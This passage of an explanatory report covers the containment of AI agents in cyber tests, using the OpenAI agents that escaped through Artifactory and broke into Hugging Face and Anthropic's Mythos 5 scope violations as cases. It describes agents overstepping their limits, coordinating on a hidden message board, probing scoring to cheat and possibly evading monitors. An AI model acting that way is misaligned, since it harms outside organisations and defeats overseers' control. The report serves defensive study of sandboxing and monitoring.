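Reminders about scope worked well but wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a single reminder at the start may have little effect by the time the agent reaches a real target.

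Anthropic then built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because another model adjusted the scenario to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The results are good evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than the two newer models, but they don't reliably show how often any of them would attack a real company.

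The company did not find a single cause, but it thinks one training decision contributed. When it trained Mythos 5, it left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, partly out of concern that they made models lazy. It now calls that decision a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises showed less biased reasoning.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: one permitted service

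OpenAI's agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access while attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package manager that the company hosted internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, so containment depended on the limits on what agents could make it do. The agents also shared Artifactory, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another.

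The agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get online. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find material related to their tasks. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. |
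| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. At about this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and decide that they need not stop it. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brings Artifactory down. Staff discover the takeover and rebuild the service. |
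| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, without knowing that OpenAI's agents are responsible. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It connects its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and discloses this the next day. |

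The OpenAI staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. But the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. They fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests, and agents were back online by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

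The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios reported that they also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets. An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

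Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The first agents to look for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

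The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the break-in at OpenAI itself. To get through the transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, one of which had taken part in the hack. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that the team did not think this agent had deceived them, but had no way to confirm it (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

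OpenAI's figures also point to impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, so the figures don't show how many were impossible. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

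Training had made the problem worse. In some training tasks, the intended tools were missing or broken, and agents received rewards after probing the surrounding systems for another way to finish. This probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to this explanation. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the imitation company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

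The test configuration also mattered. In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI later found that a model's rate of compromising infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt of OpenAI's public products. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked, and a single agent can be enough to open a route for others. Testers would also need to know whether the product setup lowers scores on the legitimate tasks, since they run the test to measure those scores.

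### Accident, misconfiguration and defeat of a barrier

In an accident, an agent does something within its permissions that has an effect nobody intended, as when the version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target. The useful safeguards are a sandbox whose contents testers can restore, limits on volume, and a way for the agent to report that something has broken. Better instructions would do little, because the agent was not trying to break a rule.

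In a misconfiguration, the barrier is missing or open, but the organisers think it is in place. They can find the fault by testing the barrier from every machine the agent might use. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude got online through machines it reached during the exercise, so a test from its starting point alone might have missed the fault.

OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed such a check. The company had tested it, and its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got around them through Artifactory. When an agent can get past a correctly configured barrier, testers need to remove services that lead outside or put another barrier behind the first. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation at the sandbox and an independent one around the wider computing cluster. It is also isolating,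 restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach. The two layers resemble Lu's nested design, though the protection they add depends largely on whether they share any software.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules. The request followed Anthropic's own incidents and a separate one at AISI, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. By default, the sandbox must have no outside connection except to the model, with the keys kept elsewhere, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. The rules also require live monitoring.

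Before the real test, the model should look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape. It should do this offline, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This can reveal both misconfigurations and barriers the model can defeat. But a short rehearsal with one agent could easily miss what 1,200 agents would find in several days. Anthropic recommends extended testing because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

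Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle. This would remove much of the pressure that preceded the OpenAI incident, but it is difficult to do for the hardest tests. Wijk and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited, and testers who want to find the limit of a model's ability need tasks that no model has yet solved. A task can also become impossible during a run. For example, the target of Anthropic's research model shut down automatically after 24 hours. Giving the agent a permitted way to stop covers these cases too, as long as someone has checked that it works. The version of Opus 4.6 that tried to give up had a command for doing so, but the command failed.

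Prompts must say what is in and out of scope, and phrase boundaries as instructions. A tester should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the agent can reach the internet after all, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Such an instruction nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets in AISI's simulated tests. Testers still need a barrier as well, because a few attacks remained and Mythos 5 quickly disregarded reminders.

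Some security practitioners say none of this is new. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, described similar breakouts from 2019. A prototype running on his co-founder's home network logged in to a device with its default password, then passed through a misconfigured firewall and began scanning systems beyond it. Evan Peña of the security company Armadin recalled an agent that tried to break out of its virtual machine because the flag it was looking for might be on the system behind it. Antani said the AI companies' "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" among practitioners.

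These examples support the criticism that the companies should have expected agents to get out of their tests. The precautions that Antani and Peña recommend, limiting an agent's permissions and logging everything it does, were also well known. But the Horizon3.ai prototype went through a misconfigured firewall, and Peña described only an attempt. Neither case involved hundreds of agents sharing discoveries and defeating a working barrier, as in the incident that OpenAI describes as the first known of its kind.

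Cotra draws a more pessimistic conclusion from that incident. She told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will find new holes if they have the same motives. In her view, developers need to stop models from wanting to cheat. Anthropic's incidents show that containment is still worth the effort, since the company believes they would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But if Cotra is right about the pace of progress, the fact that a sandbox contained one model is weak evidence that it will contain the next, and testers will have to attack their own sandboxes again for each stronger model.

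## Cyber ranges: building a realistic target that nobody owns

A cyber range is a network built to imitate real systems so that people can practise or measure attack and defence. The organisers own every machine in it, so an agent can break into all of them without harming anyone, provided that nothing it does reaches beyond the range. Ranges suit tests of how well a model can attack a company's network, since no company would volunteer its working systems for an uncontrolled attempt.

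### The parts of a range

The hosts are computers, usually virtual machines, that run typical office operating systems and services such as email, file storage and a login system. Simulated users are programs that generate some ordinary network traffic by logging in, opening documents and sending messages. Defenders may be people, monitoring software or other AI agents. A scoring system records how far the attacker gets, either by checking for a hidden flag or by counting completed steps.

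Inside the range, the agent can have very broad authority and no limit on volume, because the organisers can restore every machine afterwards, but its reach ends at the range's edge. The online shop's rehearsal on a copy of last month's orders works in the same way. A gap at the edge is much more dangerous in a cyber range, though, because the organisers have told the agent to attack.

Many cybersecurity tests are simpler than a cyber range. In a "capture the flag" puzzle, a model looks for a flag on one or a few machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute first adapted public puzzles of this kind, then built its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The institute's ranges have realistic network layouts, defensive tools and a mix of operating systems.

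### DETER and the National Cyber Range

Cyber ranges are older than AI agents. From 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation funded DETER, a shared testbed run by the University of Southern California, the University of California, Berkeley, and a security company. Researchers could reserve machines through a website, specify how to connect them, and run experiments that would be unsafe on the real internet. The designers had to give up some realism because makers of commercial routers did not want to open their products to modification. DETER mostly used ordinary computers running router software, and later added a few commercial routers.

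The US military's research agency, DARPA, began work on the National Cyber Range in 2008, and the Pentagon's testing organisation took it over in 2012. The range gave the armed forces an isolated place to test their systems against attacks. Operators could build a new network quickly for each test and wipe the equipment afterwards, so one test could not contaminate the next.

DETER's users included academics who had their own malware and wanted an internet connection. Under DeterLab's *Risky Experiment Support*, an experiment counted as risky if it used any malware, even code the researcher had written, or if its machines needed a direct connection to the outside. The testbed's staff looked for a way to allow some of these experiments instead of banning them or sealing them off completely.

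### Limits on the experiment and limits on the testbed

Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues set out DETER's method in the late 2000s in *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*. They argued that complete isolation makes an experiment hard to observe and control, and rules out the most interesting studies, which involve some contact with the outside. The testbed's operators have to block everything if they know nothing about an experiment, but can block less if the researcher can guarantee some limit on what it will do.

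In their example, the researchers write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, so that it shuts down unless it receives a signal, called a heartbeat, every 30 seconds. The testbed sends the heartbeats and stops them from leaving, so a copy that escapes soon shuts down. Because a fast worm could spread a long way in 30 seconds, the researchers also allow each copy only one message after each heartbeat. An escaped copy never receives a heartbeat, so it cannot send anything or infect another machine.

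The message limit would ruin a study of how fast the worm spreads, but might not affect a study of how it chooses its next target. For the first study, the researchers could drop the limit and restrict the worm to addresses that do not work on the public internet. Writing the limits down separately lets a researcher see which ones would spoil the result and ask for a different set.

Unlike Lu's nested containment, in which either boundary can hold the agent by itself, the heartbeat scheme needs both parts to work. The heartbeats must not leak outside, and the worm must self-destruct when it stops receiving them. If each part has an independent 1% chance of failing, the scheme fails about 2% of the time.

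The method therefore depends on how well the researchers can guarantee the experiment's behaviour. Wroclawski and colleagues list four grounds for a guarantee. The weakest is the researcher's belief, which they would accept by itself only when the risk is very low. Two stronger grounds are generating the code automatically with the limit built in and having someone verify the code. The fourth is enforcement by something outside the experiment, such as a wrapper that restricts what the program can do.

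Organisers have fewer of these options with an AI agent. A reviewer can read a worm's code and find the shutdown rule, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and confirm that it will stay within scope. Telling an agent to stay in scope relies on trust, and Mythos 5 showed how quickly that can fail. The organisers need to enforce the limits from outside, for instance by having the scaffold block calls to addresses beyond the range. The scaffold also provides a rough equivalent of the heartbeat, since the agent can act only while the scaffold keeps sending requests to the model, but stopping it does not stop programs that the agent has already started on other machines.

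Under DETER's plan, an experiment that broke one of its own limits could trigger anything from an email to a shutdown of that experiment. If one of the testbed's limits failed, which should never happen, the system would record the details and stop the whole testbed. OpenAI's staff did the opposite when they let a test continue after the June 2026 alert. The DETER paper described a system still under construction, so it doesn't show how often researchers would have triggered these shutdowns or how long they would have tolerated them.

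### Malware that needs the internet

The choice between realism and containment is harder for malware researchers. Many of their samples belong to botnets, networks of infected computers that take commands from a controller. With an open connection, a sample may send spam or attack strangers. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues wrote in *GQ* (2011) that a fully isolated sample will almost surely fail to work as intended because it cannot fetch its commands. That claim may be too strong for malware in general. Deng, Shi and Mirkovic later ran samples on DETER's machines to measure how much malware depends on the internet, and noted that there was very little data on the question.

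GQ was a "farm" of deliberately infected machines that Kreibich and colleagues had run for six years. A gateway stood between the farm and the internet. Whenever a machine opened a connection, the gateway queried a separate server, which selected one or more of six treatments for it. The last column gives examples of how the same treatments could apply to an agent's connections.

| Treatment | What happens to the connection | Possible use with an agent |
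|---|---|---|
| Forward | It goes through unchanged | Reading a documentation site |
| Limit the rate | It goes through, up to a set speed | Slowing bulk downloads |
| Drop | It goes nowhere | Refusing uploads |
| Redirect | It goes to a different machine | Installing software from a local copy of a public library |
| Reflect | It goes to a stand-in server inside the farm | Accepting emails without delivering them |
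| Rewrite | The server alters its contents on the way | Removing passwords from a request |

The researchers started each new sample with no outside access. All its traffic went to a "sink", a server that accepted everything and gave no meaningful reply. They studied what the sample was trying to do, allowed the narrowest piece of traffic that looked safe and necessary, and ran it again. For example, they might allow requests for only one kind of web address, because allowing all web traffic would also let attacks through. They repeated this until the sample could receive its orders but could not carry out the harmful ones.

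This caution proved useful in 2008, when the researchers were running machines from the Storm botnet. Articles at the time often said that these particular machines only relayed messages and did nothing malicious themselves. GQ let out only the relay traffic, and that June the researchers found that someone had tried to use the machines to tamper with websites, but the attempts had ended in the sink. A looser policy based on the published descriptions would have let them through.

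In 2009, samples from another botnet, Waledac, stopped working because GQ's imitation mail server did not greet them as Google's server would. The researchers let one spam-free test email through to Google. Google recognised the sample's unusual greeting, and the farm's addresses soon appeared on a public blocklist. The researchers stopped allowing such messages and had the imitation server fetch the greeting from the real one and pass it on. They foresaw an arms race if malware checked its surroundings more closely.

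Some failures of realism were hard to spot. At one point the samples made many connections to the imitation mail server, but some delivered no messages because the server followed the official mail standard more strictly than the malware did. Testers who count an agent's tool calls could make the same mistake by concluding that the agent had declined to send an email when the mock service had rejected the format.

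Kreibich and colleagues were confident that they could prevent harm, even if a sample sometimes would not run. Botlab's developers, who had built a similar system for studying spam, were less confident. They stopped analysing new samples because even a harmless-looking control message might cause infected machines elsewhere to do damage. GQ's developers also acknowledged that they could not automatically verify their policies, and that writing each one took a lot of manual work.

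Their confidence depended on two conditions that agents are less likely to meet. First, they had to tell control traffic from attack traffic, which they could do because most samples contacted their controllers in a recognisable way. An agent may use the same kind of web request to read a manual, look up a flaw or leak a file, and it can change its approach mid-run. Second, they assumed a sample could not break out of its virtual machine. A server that decides on each connection would itself become a target, as Artifactory did at OpenAI.

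Filtered access may also make a run impossible to repeat. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that a malware sample's behavior is affected by outside servers the researchers cannot control. Testers who redirect an agent to a saved copy of a website avoid this problem, but the agent then works with an older and smaller internet.

### "The Last Ones" and "Zero Energy"

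AISI now uses ranges to measure how far an agent can get through a network without human help. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. On a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later one in six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance.

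A later test on this range included Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are longer and need more specialised knowledge, so reaching step 17 does not mean doing half the work. The agencies that ran the test said the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network.

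For its hardest range, Zero Energy, AISI spent five months on a much better protected network. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", in the words of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI published these results on 1 December 2026:

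| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of using the model | $168 | $429 | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so its rate under these conditions is probably higher. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot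 longer".

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the public versions perform. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the gap between it and the newer models remains striking. It is harder to say how the Astra models would have done without that access.

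### What a range result supports

These results are strong evidence of capability, and AISI obtained them without touching any company's working network. They support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its "Critical" rating for cyber capability. They do not show what an agent would do if it were not told to attack, because every agent on the range was told to.

A failure on a range is weaker evidence than a success, because an attacker may have better tools or a higher token limit than the testers did. The consulting firm Booz Allen told 18 models to break into a corporate network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. When the firm gave better attack software to a model it had ranked 15th, that model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. On AISI's earlier ranges, raising the limit from 10 million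 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

The absence of defenders matters more for a slow attack than for a fast one. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, and in that time staff at a well-run company might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. Organisers can measure how much defenders matter by adding them, and researchers have begun to set attacking agents against defending ones. The result then depends on both sides' skill, so an attack may succeed only because the defender was poor. Human defenders also learn from each run, so the test is hard to repeat under the same conditions.

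Real networks are usually untidier than ranges, with forgotten accounts, old machines and software that nobody remembers installing. Some of this would give an attacker more weaknesses to find, and some would slow it down with dead ends. To correct a range score for untidiness, evaluators would need to know which effect is larger, and that probably varies from one company to another.

A planted weakness gives the agent an advantage that a real network might not, but it also guarantees that the task is possible. Without one, AISI could not have been sure beforehand that Zero Energy could be solved. If it had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have told whether the model was a weak attacker or the network was secure. The Astra models' successes showed that the range could be solved. Until a model solves it, a range with no planted route may be impossible, so its organisers have particular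 reason to give the agent a way to stop.

The names used on a range can affect outsiders, as happened to a real company that shared a name with Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target. Internet standards reserve some web address endings, including .test and .example, that no company can register. These are safe to use, but an agent may recognise them as signs of a test. Organisers who want a more natural address can register one themselves, so that they also own it on the real internet. This protects against a mistaken target, but if the range has outbound access, as in the AISI tests behind the incident of July 2026, an agent can still go looking elsewhere and reach other people's systems.

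## Supervision: what a person watching can stop

When an agent can reach outsiders, either because the barriers have a fault or because the trial requires it, the remaining protection is a person who can refuse an action or stop the run. How much that person can prevent depends on when they see the action, how fast the agent works and whether they are paying attention.

### Approval, live watching and review

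Supervision takes three forms. Under prior approval, the scaffold holds each action until a person allows it. Under live watching, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person follows its work and can stop it. Under review, a person reads the record after the run ends.

Prior approval can prevent even the first harmful action if the approver understands the request. A request is hard to understand when one command starts a program that does many things. Lu suggests that several supervisors, human or AI, assess an action independently, then compare their findings, because one supervisor may miss a consequence outside their expertise. This takes time, so testers should decide beforehand which actions need more than one opinion.

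A person watching an agent live usually doesn't stop the first harmful action but prevents some of the later ones. Live watching suits agents that work slowly or whose mistakes are easy to fix.

Reviewing a run after it ends cannot prevent harm in that run, but it lets the organisers warn the people affected and fix the fault before the next one. Its value depends on how many runs they review. Anthropic concedes that before the summer of 2026 it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Its first full search found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and even a 10% sample would have missed all six about half the time.

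### Estimating the exposure

A rough estimate shows how much an agent could do before somebody stops it:

exposure = actions per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect × worst loss per action

The first two terms give the number of actions the agent can complete after it starts to go wrong. The minutes include the time it takes to notice the problem, raise the alarm, decide what to do and shut the agent down. If no action can cause a loss greater than a known amount, multiplying by that amount gives a ceiling on the total loss.

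One hypothetical agent buys supplies, placing an order every ten minutes with a limit of $500 per order. Another writes software and runs 30 commands a minute, each of which would cost at most $5 to fix.

| | Purchasing agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 0.1 | 30 |
| Worst loss per action | $500 | $5 |
| Exposure if the stop takes one minute | $500 (one order) | $150 |
| Exposure if the stop takes one hour | $3,000 | $9,000 |

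The formula gives $50 for the purchasing agent with a one-minute stop, but the agent can't place a tenth of an order, so the table shows the cost of a whole one. With an hour's delay, the coding agent can do three times as much damage as the purchasing agent, although each of its mistakes costs a hundredth as much. A faster stop is therefore the best protection against the coding agent. A person could approve all six of the purchasing agent's orders in an hour, but nobody could approve the coding agent's 1,800 commands in that time.

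Several agents running at once can take many more actions before a person stops them. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the July intrusion. If there were between 20,000 and 90,000, spread evenly over the three days of the break-in, the agents took about 5 to 21 actions a minute. At that rate, an hour's delay in stopping them would have allowed roughly 300 to 1,250 more actions.

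The estimate fails for irreversible actions. The worst loss from a reversible action is roughly what it takes to undo it, plus any harm done in the meantime, and organisers can usually put a limit on that. The loss from a leaked password or a deleted database with no backup has no such limit, and it may keep growing after the agent has stopped. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI in a single action, and fifteen systems then installed it. Stopping the agent a minute after the upload would have kept it out of the security company's database but would not have prevented the installations.

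About 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic examined in early 2026 appeared irreversible. At that rate, the coding agent would take about 14 irreversible actions an hour, few enough that a person could consider each one properly beforehand. Organisers can therefore require prior approval for irreversible actions and use live watching and volume limits for the rest, as long as the scaffold can identify which actions are irreversible.

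### The safety driver in Tempe

The estimate assumes that the person watching will react. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles per hour. Its system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, the braking Uber allowed it to do could no longer prevent one. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the operator.

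The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators. It said Uber had done too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The company had earlier removed a second operator from its test cars. Managers could check recordings of operators at the wheel afterwards, but rarely did.

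Someone watching an AI agent faces the same problem, possibly for longer. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and most of what an agent does in that time looks routine. As agents improve, watchers see fewer faults and have less reason to stay alert. Organisers can measure how long a watcher takes to stop the agent by staging harmless faults without warning. That measurement is a better figure for the exposure estimate than the time it takes to press a button.

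### Approval fatigue

Prior approval makes the agent wait for an answer, which seems to avoid this problem, but a person can answer without reading the request. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission requests, and warned of approval fatigue, in which people pay less and less attention to what they are approving.

Users may be reviewing requests carefully even though they approve 93% of them. If one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Someone who approved 93% of requests at random would let through 93% of the harmful ones. Testers would have to plant requests that should be refused and count how many each reviewer approves to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

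Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be replacing prior approval with live watching, which is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo. But if a trial depends on prior approval, the organisers should make sure that the supervisor cannot turn off the approval requirement.

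### Monitors that assist people

A large test produces far more text than people can read. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October 2026 that the leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When the classifier recognises an attempt, the delay in the exposure estimate is zero, so the classifier can prevent even an irreversible action. Any attempt it misses continues until something else stops it.

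Under Anthropic's requirements for outside testers, the live monitor can be a model or a set of rules. The monitor receives the scope of the exercise and checks the tested model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against it. If the tested model goes out of scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a related classifier to decide which actions can go ahead without asking the user, and its error rates give some idea of how often such tools make mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. At 1,800 commands an hour, a 0.4% error rate would produce about seven false alarms an hour. That is tolerable if the agent only has to find another way to do its work, but a monitor that ended the run each time would make a long trial impossible.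 A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

OpenAI still leaves the decision to stop to its staff. Its new monitoring tools should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and the pause, which corresponds to the $9,000 in the table. OpenAI says it is working towards responses that vary with the severity of the problem, and eventually fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

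A fast agent can do a lot in an hour, but the rule improves on what happened in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a test and let the test continue. Staff must now pause if they are unsure, though the rule doesn't help when they are confident and wrong. At Anthropic, for example, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long.

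OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, but they were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The company estimates its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same behaviour. A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent its goals, as Fortune notes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. Records of network traffic are a useful check because they do not depend on what the model writes.

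Monitoring can also change the behaviour it is meant to record. Lu recommends a silent monitor, which records the agent's activity through a one-way channel and sends its findings only to the testers or authorised controls. Blocking an action partly reveals the monitor, because the agent can see that the action failed. This matters most in training, where a model could learn to avoid whatever triggers the monitor. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging such evasion. In a well-contained test, the organisers can let minor violations continue and watch what the agent does next, but they have much less reason to wait when the agent can reach real outsiders.

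Outside testers have found gaps in monitoring of this kind, so organisers should not assume that a run without alerts was harmless.

### Stopping work already in motion

Even if someone stops an agent quickly, some of what it started may continue. An agent can delegate a task to another agent, schedule an action for later or launch a program that runs on its own. The purchasing agent might have set up a weekly order with a supplier, which would continue after someone shut the agent down. Saved instructions and shared memory can also influence other agents after the run ends. The exposure estimate therefore covers the time until the last of this work stops.

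Stopping an agent can trigger new activity. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so testers have to disable the waiting task before they stop the agent. The DETER researchers instead used a similar signal for safety, and their worm shut down when the signal stopped.

Lu's solution is coordinated shutdown. Throughout the run, the test environment records the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. When a stopping condition is met, a shutdown controller uses those records to find related work, cancel running or waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The agents must not be able to alter the records or the controller.

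The method depends on complete records. A scaffold can log a request to create a second agent, but it may not record what a program does after the agent launches it. Revoking access helps when records are incomplete, because even a program nobody knows about loses its passwords and network connection. Organisers of a small trial can prepare to revoke access by giving the agent its own accounts and keys, which they can cancel without disrupting anyone else's work.

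A coordinated shutdown affects only what the testers control. It cannot recall an email or restore another organisation's system, and it might not stop a program that the agent has left running on that system. For those, the testers need help from the system's owner.

### The US agencies' ten practices

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for such incidents. They were the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies call such systems "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term for advanced AI. They arrange ten practices in five stages:

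| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls and put them in place. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the unwanted activity and shut it down. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
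| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

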